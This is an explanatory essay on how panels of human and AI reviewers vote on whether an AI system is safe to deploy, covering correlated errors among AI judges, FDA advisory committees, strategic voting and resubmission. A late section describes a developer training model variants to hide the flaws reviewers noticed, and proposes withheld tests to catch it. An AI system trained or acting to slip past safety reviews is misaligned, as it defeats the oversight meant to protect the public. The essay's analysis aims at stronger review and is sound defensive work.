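Statisticians measure this overlap by the correlation between reviewers' errors. Each reviewer's record has a 1 for every candidate she gets wrong and a 0 for every one she gets right. The correlation r between two records is 0 if knowing one reviewer's errors doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if both are always wrong about the same candidates. Suppose two reviewers are each wrong 20% of the time. When the first is wrong, the second is also wrong 20% of the time if r = 0, and 44% of the time if r = 0.3.

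For n reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Let v be the variance of one reviewer's record. If errors are independent, the share of a panel of n reviewers that is wrong has variance v/n. If errors have a positive correlation r, reviewers tend to be wrong together, and the variance rises to (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). The effective number of reviewers is the size of a panel with independent errors that would have this variance.

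Seven reviewers at r = 0.3 therefore count as 7/2.8 = 2.5 votes. A hundred would count as 3.26, and no panel at that r can exceed 1/r, or 3.33. Lowering r to 0.1 would make the original seven count as 4.4 votes, more than any number of reviewers could at r = 0.3.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. Two panels with the same average correlation can fail in different ways. Everybody on one panel might occasionally be wrong together, while a few members of the other might share a blind spot that matters only when the rest are divided.

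### When everyone reads the same report

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, showed that shared evidence sets a stricter limit on a panel's accuracy. Condorcet's independence assumption requires that nothing except the truth influences all the votes. In a courtroom, and on many expert panels, voters learn about the truth only through evidence that they all see. Dietrich and List proved that, as such a panel grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is typically below 1. Depending on how much certainty a conviction requires, even an enormous jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

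The effect on a safety panel can be large. Suppose seven reviewers read the same test report, which points to the right verdict 95% of the time (all figures here are invented). Each reviewer votes the way the report points 80% of the time, and they misread it independently. Safe and unsafe candidates are equally common. The table compares the odds that a candidate is safe in this example with the odds from the previous section, where each reviewer was right 80% of the time and all errors were independent.

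| Approvals out of seven | Odds with independent errors | Odds with one shared report |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 64 to 1 | 14.7 to 1 |
| 6 | 1,024 to 1 | 18.7 to 1 |
| 7 | 16,384 to 1 | 19.0 to 1 |

If seven reviewers who read the same report all approve the candidate, the report is almost certainly favourable, but a favourable report is wrong one time in twenty. When a wrong approval is 20 times as bad as a wrong rejection, five independent approvals are enough to pass the candidate, but even a thousand approvals based on one shared report are not.

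A panel that checks only its average correlation could easily miss a rare failure that affects every reviewer. In the example, each reviewer is right 77% of the time and the average correlation r is only about 0.1, so the seven reviewers count as 4.4 independent votes. Yet just four independent reviewers with that accuracy would give odds of 126 to 1 if they all approved.

New evidence still helps when adding more reviewers of the same report does not. If a second team tested the candidate independently and its report was equally reliable, two favourable reports would give odds of 361 to 1 before anyone voted. The teams would need different methods, since the same flawed test would probably give both the same wrong result. A reviewer who attacks the model herself also partly avoids the limit set by the shared report, because she brings evidence the others have not seen.

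### Panels of AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models, often several at a time, to grade the output of other models. Researchers can give these AI judges thousands of questions with known answers and measure how often they are wrong on the same questions.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth only 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. In a simulation with the same error rates but independent errors, the majority was right about 94% of the time. The simulation allowed for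 differences in difficulty between pairs, which explained only 6.8% of the gap.

Unanimity was also a weak guarantee of correctness. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges. A safety panel that requires unanimity from AI reviewers may therefore get far less protection than the jury theorem suggests.

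Kohli repeated the exercise on two more sets of sentence pairs and on RewardBench, a test in which the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers. Each time, the panel was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 votes, and its majority scored 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points below its best member. A panel cannot just defer to its best member, though, because identifying that member requires an answer key. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

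Other studies found similar overlap in very different tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters.

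A panel can still be useful when its votes are worth only a few independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt, that check product labels for online shops. Together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge.

Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key is wrong about a question, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the judges seem to err together. When Hossain and colleagues deliberately corrupted up to 10% of the answers for a panel of small models, the correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. The problem could be bigger for strong models. If 2% of a key were wrong, those questions could account for about a quarter of the recorded errors of a judge that scores 92%.

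### Whether mixing models or weighting them helps

Choosing judges from different companies helped somewhat in *SynthAVE*, where the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel were all made up of judges from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the closest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's value from 2.2 votes to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

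Better models seem to have more errors in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors were more correlated between accurate models than between weak ones in several large collections of results. It also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Two models from different companies may therefore count as only one independent reviewer on a panel.

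Hossain and colleagues tested several combinations on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection made for safety training.

| Panel | Effective votes, RewardBench | Majority right, RewardBench | Effective votes, safety data | Majority right, safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 1.6 | 88.2% | 1.8 | 65.3% |
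| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The most independent panel combined strong and weak judges, whose errors were largely unrelated. On RewardBench, it was less accurate than the three leading models from different companies because the weak judges were often wrong. On the safety data, where the strong judges lost most of their advantage, the mixed panel did best. The three leading models were right 71% of the time individually but only 68% by majority vote. With 300 pairs, differences of two or three points could be due to chance, so mixed panels are promising but unproven for safety work.

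Weighting judges by skill helped very little. Kohli tried the Dawid and Skene method from the previous section, which estimates reliability from agreement. On the first set of sentence pairs, it was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less than a plain majority, as one would expect when judges agree on their mistakes. Weights from an answer key raised accuracy only to 72.2%. Across all four data sets, the best method that worked consistently closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. A method that used the correlations between judges closed about 21% on one data set but did worse than a plain majority on another.

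### The FDA's advisory committees

The best-documented expert panels that vote on acceptability advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), mostly on whether to approve new drugs. Their members are mainly outside doctors and scientists, with some representatives of patients, consumers and industry. They study the company's trials and the FDA's own analysis, question both sides in public and then vote, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports a median of 15 members per meeting, about half of them temporary.

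Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The committees voted on new drugs 219 times, with 149 votes in favour, 66 against and four ties. One year after the vote, the FDA had approved 85% of the drugs with a positive vote and declined to approve 88% of those with a negative one.

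The two figures diverge over a longer period. By November 2022, the FDA had approved 97% of the drugs with positive votes, while only 67% of those with negative votes remained unapproved. Approval took a median of 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. New evidence may have emerged in many of the slower cases, so the agency was not necessarily overruling its advisers, but it rarely called the committee back to examine any new evidence. Eight drugs returned for a second vote, including six that had failed the first. All eight passed, and the FDA approved them.

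High agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees does not show that the committees were right. Daval and colleagues suggest that the committees may persuade the FDA, that they may predict what the FDA already intends, or that the FDA may organise meetings to favour the outcome it wants. The committees and the FDA also read largely the same application, so a misleading trial could lead both to the same wrong conclusion.

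Daval and colleagues recorded only which side won, so it is unclear whether a bigger margin carries more weight with the FDA. Individual cases conflict. The FDA never approved volanesorsen after a 12–8 vote in favour, and it approved four of the five products with tied votes. But it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021 after a nearly unanimous vote against it.

Financial ties could also make members err in the same direction. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found only a weak link between ties to drug companies and votes for approval when it used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. When it used a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise was more strongly associated with their votes.

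### From voting in turn to voting at once

Until 2007, members of FDA advisory committees usually voted one after another. Susan Wood, writing when the FDA proposed to change this, described members commenting and voting in public, each knowing the earlier votes. The final guidance, FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), recommended uniform procedures. According to Fiano's *FDA Addresses Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest* (2008), the agency wanted simultaneous votes to prevent "voting momentum", in which earlier votes influence later ones, even subconsciously. The agency also planned to publish each member's vote.

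The share of unanimous votes fell from around 45% before the change to 26% afterwards. *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (Newham and Midjord, 2018) used more than ten thousand individual votes from both periods to estimate how much of the earlier agreement was herding. A member herds by voting against their own judgement because others have voted differently. A later version, *Do Expert Panelists Herd* (2019), estimated that around half of the members were willing to herd, and that 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes. The second figure is much lower because a member who is willing to follow the others often agrees with them anyway. Both figures depend on a statistical model of members' private beliefs, which nobody observed.

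Simultaneous voting does not remove the influence of the discussion before it. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* analysed meetings of an FDA panel on heart devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats gave them a later turn to speak were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or simultaneously. The study is better evidence that speaking order matters than of how it works. The result seems to count against herding, since members who simply follow earlier speakers should join the majority, but the study excluded unanimous votes, which successful herding would produce.

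### Reasons behind the FDA votes

A negative FDA committee vote can mean several things. Daval and colleagues found that the wording of questions on the same regulatory issue varied substantially. For the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, the committees voted to delay approval until further trial results arrived, which is closer to "not yet" than to "unsafe". The FDA approved both drugs before those results were available.

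The committee's 6–3 vote on 30 April 2026 against AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant drew a similar complaint. In the trial, patients switched to the drug when a blood test revealed a mutation, before scans showed that their cancer had grown. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer regulator who attended, said in McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that panellists fixated on the lack of a survival benefit, although the trial was too small to establish one. She thought it would have been more useful to discuss the switching strategy and how to design future trials of it. The 6–3 count does not show how many members doubted the drug, the strategy or the trial.

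Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, once suggested that committees might do better to deliberate without voting, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. But he called the system "amazing" and considered outside opinions extremely useful to FDA staff. The newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills argued against playing down the votes. A published vote makes it obvious when an agency departs from its advisers. Without one, officials can choose which comments to emphasise. A panel can keep such departures visible by publishing its vote along with each member's main reason.

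### The committees in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, the FDA's drug chief, George Tidmarsh, said that the agency "would like to get away" from advisory committee votes on individual drugs. He considered them redundant now that the FDA was publishing its rejection letters. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, responded in KFF Health News that meetings let the FDA seek advice before it decides, whereas the letters only explain decisions it has already made. BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms* reported that Tidmarsh soon denied saying the FDA would abandon the committees, and he resigned in November.

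The FDA went against three of its seven advisory committee votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven decisions are too few to show that its policy changed, because at the old rate three or more disagreements would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

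The agency also convened panels of a different kind that year, on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre and attended the hormone panel, told KFF Health News that the commissioner had packed it with people who agreed with him. Reviewers chosen because they agree with the person appointing them will tend to make the same mistakes, even if they never speak to each other. Any AI developer whose leadership appoints its reviewers runs the same risk.

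In April 2026, the FDA held its first committee meeting on a drug application in nine months, to discuss camizestrant. In June, its vaccine advisers voted 9–0 for Moderna's new flu vaccine (BioSpace, *Moderna’s mRNA flu shot wins unanimous support at FDA adcomm*). In July, a panel narrowly backed broader use of four peptides despite little substantive evidence that they were safe or beneficial (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).

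Later that month, another committee voted 9–3 against a cell therapy for muscular dystrophy and 10–3 for RP1, a melanoma treatment. FDA reviewers had called the main RP1 trial "not interpretable", and the agency's deadline passed without a decision, according to BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust*. If the reviewers are right about the trial, ten votes for approval based on it are little more evidence than one. Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026) describes the national search for new committee members that the FDA began on 30 September. The search suggests that the FDA intends to keep using these committees.

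### What carries over to AI reviewers

AI reviewers who all receive the developer's test report are relying on the same evidence, like an FDA committee with a single trial. They also need a definition of "acceptable" as much as human reviewers do, because without one they may all make the same wrong assumption about what it means.

Herding is easier to prevent with AI reviewers, because a developer can run each model separately without showing it the other answers. This prevents only the errors that spread through communication. The models in Kohli's study answered separately, and together they were still worth only about two independent votes.

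Human committees may start with more variety. Using the labels in the same data, Kohli estimated that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. The comparison somewhat favours people because the human majority also supplied the correct answers. Labelling sentences is also very different from judging a drug, but the FDA's records cannot provide a better estimate because nobody has an answer key showing which drugs deserved approval. An advantage of AI reviewers is that a developer can test them on thousands of cases with known flaws and measure how often they miss the same flaws.

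### Discussing first or voting first

Discussion is most valuable when one reviewer knows something the others do not. Suppose Reviewer 4, who rejects A in the example with five reviewers, has found a way to make A give instructions for a cyberattack. A passes three to two if the panel votes without talking, but if she shows the others how before the vote, the three who would have passed A will probably change their votes.

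When reviewers discuss their evidence, their votes become more alike but can also become more accurate. Seven independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority decision 87.4% of the time. If sharing evidence led all seven to a single view that was right 90% of the time, they would in effect cast one vote, but the panel would be right more often. If they instead copied a confident colleague who was right 70% of the time, the panel's accuracy would fall from 87.4% to 70%.

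Voting before discussion protects the panel against copying but leaves private evidence unused. A panel can get most of the benefits of both independent voting and discussion by voting twice. Each reviewer first votes privately and writes down her main reason and any evidence the others may lack. The chair then circulates the reasons and evidence without names, the panel discusses them, and everyone votes again at the same time. The second vote decides the outcome, and the panel records both votes.

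The FDA studies support the simultaneous second vote but do not test the private first one. Reviewers who have already recorded a vote may be reluctant to change it, though keeping the first votes anonymous should reduce that reluctance. The record also helps whoever acts on the result interpret changes between the votes. If A moves from three approvals to none because Reviewer 4 demonstrated an attack, the change reflects new evidence. If it moves from three to five and nobody can name a new fact, the two extra approvals should count for very little.

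## When reviewers or developers act strategically

A private, simultaneous vote stops reviewers from copying one another, but they may still vote against their own evidence. A reviewer who wants the panel to decide correctly can have good reason to approve a candidate that looks unsafe to her. Developers can resubmit a rejected candidate, or submit ten versions and wait for one to pass. The error rates given so far apply when reviewers vote honestly and the developer makes a single attempt.

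### When a single vote matters

On a panel of seven with a quota of five, one reviewer's vote changes the result only if exactly four of the other six approve. Voting theorists call her vote *pivotal* in that case. She does not know how the others voted, but her vote matters only if four colleagues were reassured by what they saw and two were not. A careful reviewer therefore votes as if this were true, and weighs it together with her own evidence.

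If a seven-member panel must approve a system unanimously, a reviewer's vote changes the outcome only when the other six approve. A reviewer who has found a problem may therefore assume that the other six approve, conclude that they are more likely to be right than she is, and approve too.

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (1998) analysed this reasoning for criminal juries in *Convicting the Innocent*. In a safety panel, deploying a candidate corresponds to convicting a defendant, since both require a unanimous vote. Approving an unsafe candidate therefore corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant. Each reviewer privately receives a good or bad signal about the candidate, which is correct with probability p. All reviewers want to deploy the candidate only if the probability that it is safe is at least t, and they do not talk before the vote.

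Suppose seven reviewers each have a signal that is right 80% of the time, safe and unsafe candidates are equally common, and t is 90%. Deployment then requires odds of 9 to 1 that the candidate is safe, which means a wrong approval counts as nine times as bad as a wrong rejection.

Suppose a reviewer has a bad signal, and the other six vote honestly and all approve. Their votes give odds of 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. Her signal divides this by 4, leaving 1,024 to 1, so she should approve. But if everyone approved regardless of their signals, the approvals would contain no information. Her bad signal would leave odds of only 1 to 4, so she should reject. In equilibrium, where no reviewer can do better by changing only her own vote, reviewers with good signals always approve and those with bad signals approve some of the time.

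### Solving for the equilibrium

Let s be the probability that a reviewer with a bad signal approves. She then approves a safe candidate with probability p + (1 − p)s and an unsafe one with probability (1 − p) + ps. For her to be willing to vote either way after a bad signal, the odds when her vote is pivotal must exactly equal the odds she requires. With an even prior and n reviewers, this means

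((1 − p)/p) × [(p + (1 − p)s) / ((1 − p) + ps)]ⁿ⁻¹ = t/(1 − t).

In the example, this becomes

¼ × [(0.8 + 0.2s) / (0.2 + 0.8s)]⁶ = 9.

The fraction in brackets must therefore be the sixth root of 36, about 1.817, which gives s ≈ 0.35. Each approval now multiplies the odds of safety by 1.8 instead of 4, because some approvals come from reviewers with bad signals.

A reviewer approves a safe candidate 87.0% of the time and an unsafe one 47.9% of the time. Raising both figures to the seventh power gives the second row of the table.

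| Rule and behaviour | Safe candidates passed | Unsafe candidates passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | 21.0% | 0.0013% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 37.6% | 0.58% |
| Five of seven, honest votes | 85.2% | 0.47% |

When reviewers vote strategically, a unanimity rule passes about 450 times as many unsafe candidates as it would if they voted honestly. It also passes more unsafe candidates and fails more safe ones than a quota of five.

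Honest voting is an equilibrium with a quota of five. A reviewer's vote is pivotal when four of the others approve and two reject, which puts the odds that the system is safe at 16 to 1. A good signal raises them to 64 to 1, so she should approve, and a bad signal lowers them to 4 to 1, so she should reject. With a quota of six, the odds after a bad signal would be 64 to 1, and she would be tempted to approve. With a quota of four, the odds after a good signal would be only 4 to 1, and she would be tempted to reject. So the quota that minimises the loss from errors under honest voting also gives these reviewers no reason to vote dishonestly.

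Larger panels do not solve the problem with unanimity. As the panel in the example grows, the share of unsafe candidates it passes rises towards 0.84%, and the share of safe candidates it passes falls towards 30%. If the rule instead requires any fixed percentage of pass votes below 100%, both error rates fall towards zero as the panel grows.

Having reviewers vote one after another does not solve the problem either. As *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* notes, Dekel and Piccione (2000) showed that the same predictions hold for sequential votes. Under unanimity, a strategic reviewer already votes as if everyone else will approve, so hearing some of those approvals first does not change the reviewer's vote.

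### What discussion changes

The model leaves out discussion. According to Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, this is partly why Feddersen cautioned that the model was not a recommendation for reform. In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, Peter Coughlan (2000) took into account that real jurors can talk before voting and that a trial can end in a mistrial. He found general conditions under which each of these features makes honest voting an equilibrium, and showed that unanimity then performs better than any alternative.

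Suppose the seven reviewers tell each other their signals before voting. If each requires 90% confidence to approve, they will all approve when at least five signals are good and all reject otherwise. Nobody gains by lying, since everyone wants the same decision from the same evidence. A unanimity rule then passes the same candidates as an honest vote with a quota of five.

When a jury must be unanimous to convict or acquit, a single juror who refuses to convict causes a mistrial, not an acquittal. A safety panel could similarly require unanimity to approve or reject a candidate, and send it to a new panel whenever reviewers disagree. A reviewer's vote then changes the outcome in two cases. If the others all approve, her rejection leads to another review instead of deployment. If they all reject, her approval leads to another review instead of a final rejection. When her signal suggests the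 candidate is unsafe, the second case is about four times as likely as the first, so she usually does better by rejecting.

In the example, honest voting is an equilibrium under this procedure unless another review costs almost nothing. If each panel had independent evidence, about 0.006% of safe candidates and 0.006% of unsafe ones would get the wrong verdict. But a panel would reach unanimity only 21% of the time, so a decision would take nearly five panels on average. Few developers could find that many qualified reviewers, let alone independent evidence for all of them.

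Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, showed more broadly that many different rules allow the same equilibrium outcomes if members can talk before voting. For juries, the published version excludes only the rules that require unanimity to convict or to acquit. The proof relies on members being able to agree during discussion to all vote the same way. With a quota of five out of seven, a single dissenter then cannot change the result, so nobody gains by breaking the agreement. If approval must be unanimous, one reviewer can block the candidate by breaking it.

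The result concerns what could happen under each rule, but a real panel may settle on different outcomes under different rules. Discussion also works less well if reviewers have different standards for passing a system. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* proves that unanimity can support completely honest debate only if everyone knows that all members always want the same decision when given the same evidence.

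Suppose one of the seven reviewers in the example requires 99.9% confidence, while the others still require 90%. If everyone reports honestly, the strict reviewer will block any candidate with fewer than six good signals. If a colleague has a bad signal, reporting it as good changes the outcome only when exactly five of the seven signals are good. The odds in the candidate's favor are then 64 to 1, which is enough for her but not for the strict reviewer, so she has an incentive to lie. With a quota of five, the six reviewers who require 90% could be honest with one another, since they could pass the candidate without the strict reviewer's vote.

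Reviewers can often prove what they found, which makes lying harder. If they have to show their test results, a reviewer with a bad signal can stay silent but cannot produce a good result, and a strict reviewer can treat that silence as bad news. In models where members can present verifiable evidence, unanimity can therefore reveal more information than other rules. A panel that wants to require unanimity should ask its reviewers for logs and demonstrations instead of impressions.

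### Experiments with jars and coloured balls

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory in groups of three and six. Each group had to guess which of two jars the experimenters had chosen, one with seven red balls and three blue, the other with three red and seven blue. Each member privately saw one ball from the chosen jar, a signal that was right 70% of the time. The groups voted by majority or unanimity, in some cases after a non-binding straw poll. Either correct guess paid the same, so the threshold for "conviction" was a probability of only one half.

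Under unanimity without a straw poll, the theory predicted that members whose ball pointed to "innocent" would vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. The actual rates were 36% and 48%. Members often voted against their own signal, and did so more in the larger groups, but the increase was smaller than predicted.

Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's warning. When everyone must agree, wrong convictions fall sharply if members vote even modestly less strategically than predicted. A group of six that voted as the theory predicts would convict an innocent defendant 18.6% of the time. If members with an "innocent" signal vote to convict 48% of the time instead of the predicted 65%, this falls to about 6.5%, even if everyone with a "guilty" signal votes to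 convict. Unanimity may protect a safety panel better than the theory predicts, though still much less than it would if members voted honestly.

Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011) studied discussion more directly in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*. Their groups of nine also had to guess between two jars, using signals that were right 70% of the time, and voted by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Members all wanted the correct answer in some groups and had conflicting interests in others. Some groups could exchange typed messages before voting.

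Nine people with common interests can be right 90% of the time if they talk and pool all their signals. If they vote strategically under unanimity without talking, the theory predicts that they will be right only 66% of the time, which is worse than one member deciding alone.

Goeree and Yariv found significant differences between voting rules when participants could not talk before voting, in the directions the theory predicted. Discussion made these differences much smaller and improved decisions under every rule. Participants mostly told the truth, even in groups with conflicting interests, where the theory predicted less honesty. In experiments where members had to pay to communicate, however, the differences between rules returned.

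These experiments are good evidence that people respond to the voting rule and that free discussion weakens its effect. They are weaker evidence of how often a safety reviewer would vote against her own findings, because the participants knew exactly how reliable everyone's signals were. Safety reviewers rarely know how reliable their own findings are, or their colleagues'.

### Reviewers with other interests

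So far, the reviewers have all wanted an accurate decision. But a reviewer with shares in the developer might approve everything, and one who opposes the whole technology might reject everything. Suppose the rest of a seven-member panel votes honestly and each member is right 80% of the time. With a quota of five, one reviewer who always approves raises the share of unsafe candidates passed from 0.47% to 1.7%, and two raise it to 5.8%. One who always rejects lowers the share of safe candidates passed from 85.2% to 65.5%. Under unanimity, a reviewer who always approves does much less damage, because the other six must all approve too. One who always rejects stops every release.

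When reviewers' preferences differ less extremely, discussion can be a useful check. In *Communication and Voting with Double-Sided Information*, Doraszelski, Gerardi and Squintani modelled two people voting on whether to form a partnership. Each has some information about whether the partnership is worthwhile, but neither knows how much the other fears a mistake. They found that communication mainly serves as a double check. A person whose evidence conflicts with their inclination follows the evidence only when the other person's message confirms it. A cautious safety reviewer with favourable test results would likewise approve only if a colleague reported favourable results too.

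When the vote is only advisory, a reviewer also has to consider how leaders will use it. Suppose they need odds of only 2 to 1 before releasing a candidate and take the votes at face value. They will release any candidate with at least four approvals out of seven. A reviewer who wants odds of 9 to 1 is in the same position as under a binding quota of four. If the other six are evenly split, her good signal gives only 4 to 1, so she rejects. Leaders who expect this will start to discount rejections, which makes the count less informative.

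If the leadership ignores the vote, reviewers lose this reason to exaggerate, but they may instead vote to protect their reputations, especially if the votes are public. A leadership that wants honest advice can commit in advance to how it will use the count, or it can ask for the evidence and make its own judgement.

### When the developer tries again

A developer whose candidate fails can submit it again. Some second attempts are reasonable, because the panel may have wrongly rejected a safe candidate or the developer may have fixed the problem. The six drugs that failed a first FDA committee vote and passed a second may have done so because the evidence was better or by chance.

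Suppose a developer resubmits an unchanged candidate to seven new reviewers with independent evidence. The table compares one attempt with two ways of handling a second attempt. In the last row, the second decision counts all 14 votes and requires eight approvals, which give odds of 16 to 1.

| Procedure | Safe candidates passed | Unsafe candidates passed |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, quota of five out of seven | 85.2% | 0.47% |
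| Second attempt, first vote ignored | 97.8% | 0.93% |
| Second attempt, all 14 votes counted | 99.0% | 0.63% |

Counting the votes from earlier attempts leads to fewer wrong approvals and fewer wrong rejections than ignoring them. If the panel ignores them and a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, allowing a second attempt is still worthwhile, but allowing a third is not. By then, most safe candidates have already passed, while each new attempt gives an unsafe candidate another 0.47% chance of passing.

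Sending a candidate back to the same reviewers with the same report provides almost no new evidence. They may change their votes because they are tired of the dispute or the developer has lobbied them. A panel can reasonably refuse to vote again until the developer shows what has changed or provides a new test. If the candidate has changed, the earlier votes should count for less, unless the objection behind them still applies.

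### Submitting many variants

A developer can also prepare several variants of a model, with different safety training or filters, and release whichever one passes. If each of ten unsafe variants has an independent 0.47% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.00467)¹⁰ ≈ 4.6%.

With a hundred variants, it is about 37%. (Extra variants cause different problems when reviewers compare candidates with one another instead of judging each separately.)

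Variants of one model are unlikely to be independent. They usually share most of their weights and training data, so reviewers who miss a flaw in one will probably miss it in the others. If the panel always made the same mistake on all ten, the chance that at least one would pass would stay at 0.47%. Dependence also cannot raise this chance much above its value for independent variants. As long as each variant has a 0.47% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is at most the sum of the ten chances, 4.7%.

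A developer that learns from each vote is a bigger danger, because each new variant may be more likely to pass. Suppose it learns which problems the reviewers noticed and trains the next variant to hide them without fixing the underlying flaw. If this raises each reviewer's chance of wrongly approving from 20% to 40%, a single variant passes 9.6% of the time with a quota of five. That is about twice the chance that at least one of ten untuned variants would pass. A developer could do this without meaning to deceive anyone, by working through the panel's objections until they stop.

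If a developer submits ten variants, the panel could compensate by raising its quota to six. The chance that at least one unsafe variant passes would then be about 0.37%, provided each reviewer still wrongly approves an unsafe variant only 20% of the time. But each safe variant would pass only 57.7% of the time, down from 85.2%. It would often be better to limit the number of variants, or to require the developer to name the one it intends to release before the panel sees any results.

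The panel also needs a record of every variant submitted, including those the developer withdrew before a vote. Suppose one variant receives two approvals out of seven and a nearly identical one receives five. The second passes if the panel considers it alone. But if the difference between them doesn't affect safety, the panel has cast 14 votes on the same question, seven for and seven against, and the odds that the model is safe are even.

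Keeping all objections secret would make it harder to tune variants to the panel, but it would also prevent the developer from fixing real flaws. The panel can instead explain its objections and withhold some of its tests until the final review. A variant trained only to pass the known tests may then fail the withheld ones, while a variant with the flaw removed should pass both. The panel has to replace the withheld tests after each final review, because a developer that sees the results can train against them too.

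## Votes on each requirement and votes on the overall verdict

A developer whose candidate fails needs to know what to fix, which a count of rejections doesn't show. Suppose a candidate has to meet two requirements. Its misuse safeguards must stop people from using it to cause severe harm, and its containment must stop the system itself from reaching computers it has no permission to use. In what voting theorists call a *premise-based* procedure, the panel votes on each requirement separately and passes the candidate if both get a majority. In a *conclusion-based* procedure, each reviewer weighs the two requirements privately and casts one vote on the candidate.

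### The discursive dilemma

The two procedures can give opposite results from the same opinions. Here three reviewers, X, Y and Z, judge one candidate.

| Reviewer | Safeguards adequate? | Containment adequate? | Acceptable overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Y | Yes | No | No |
| Z | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each requirement separately, the candidate passes both by two to one, but if it votes on the overall verdict, the candidate fails by the same margin. Nobody has reasoned badly; the results differ because X and Y form the majority on safeguards, X and Z form the majority on containment, and only X belongs to both majorities.

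The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, called it a discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that reasons from several points to a conclusion. In one of their examples, workers will give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers rejects a different point and accepts the other two, so every point wins a majority even though all three workers oppose the sacrifice. A safety panel that votes on each requirement separately could likewise pass a candidate that every member would reject.

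### List and Pettit's theorem

A cleverer rule than majority voting might seem to offer a way around the dilemma. List and Pettit proved that no rule can always avoid it if the rule meets three conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of judgements that rational members might hold.
- *Anonymity*: it does not matter which member holds which judgements.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgement on a statement depends only on which members accept that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

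The theorem applies when a group of two or more members judges at least two separate statements, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. The group's judgements must also be rational in three ways. They must be complete (for each statement, the group accepts either the statement or its denial), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts any statement on the agenda that follows from those it has accepted).

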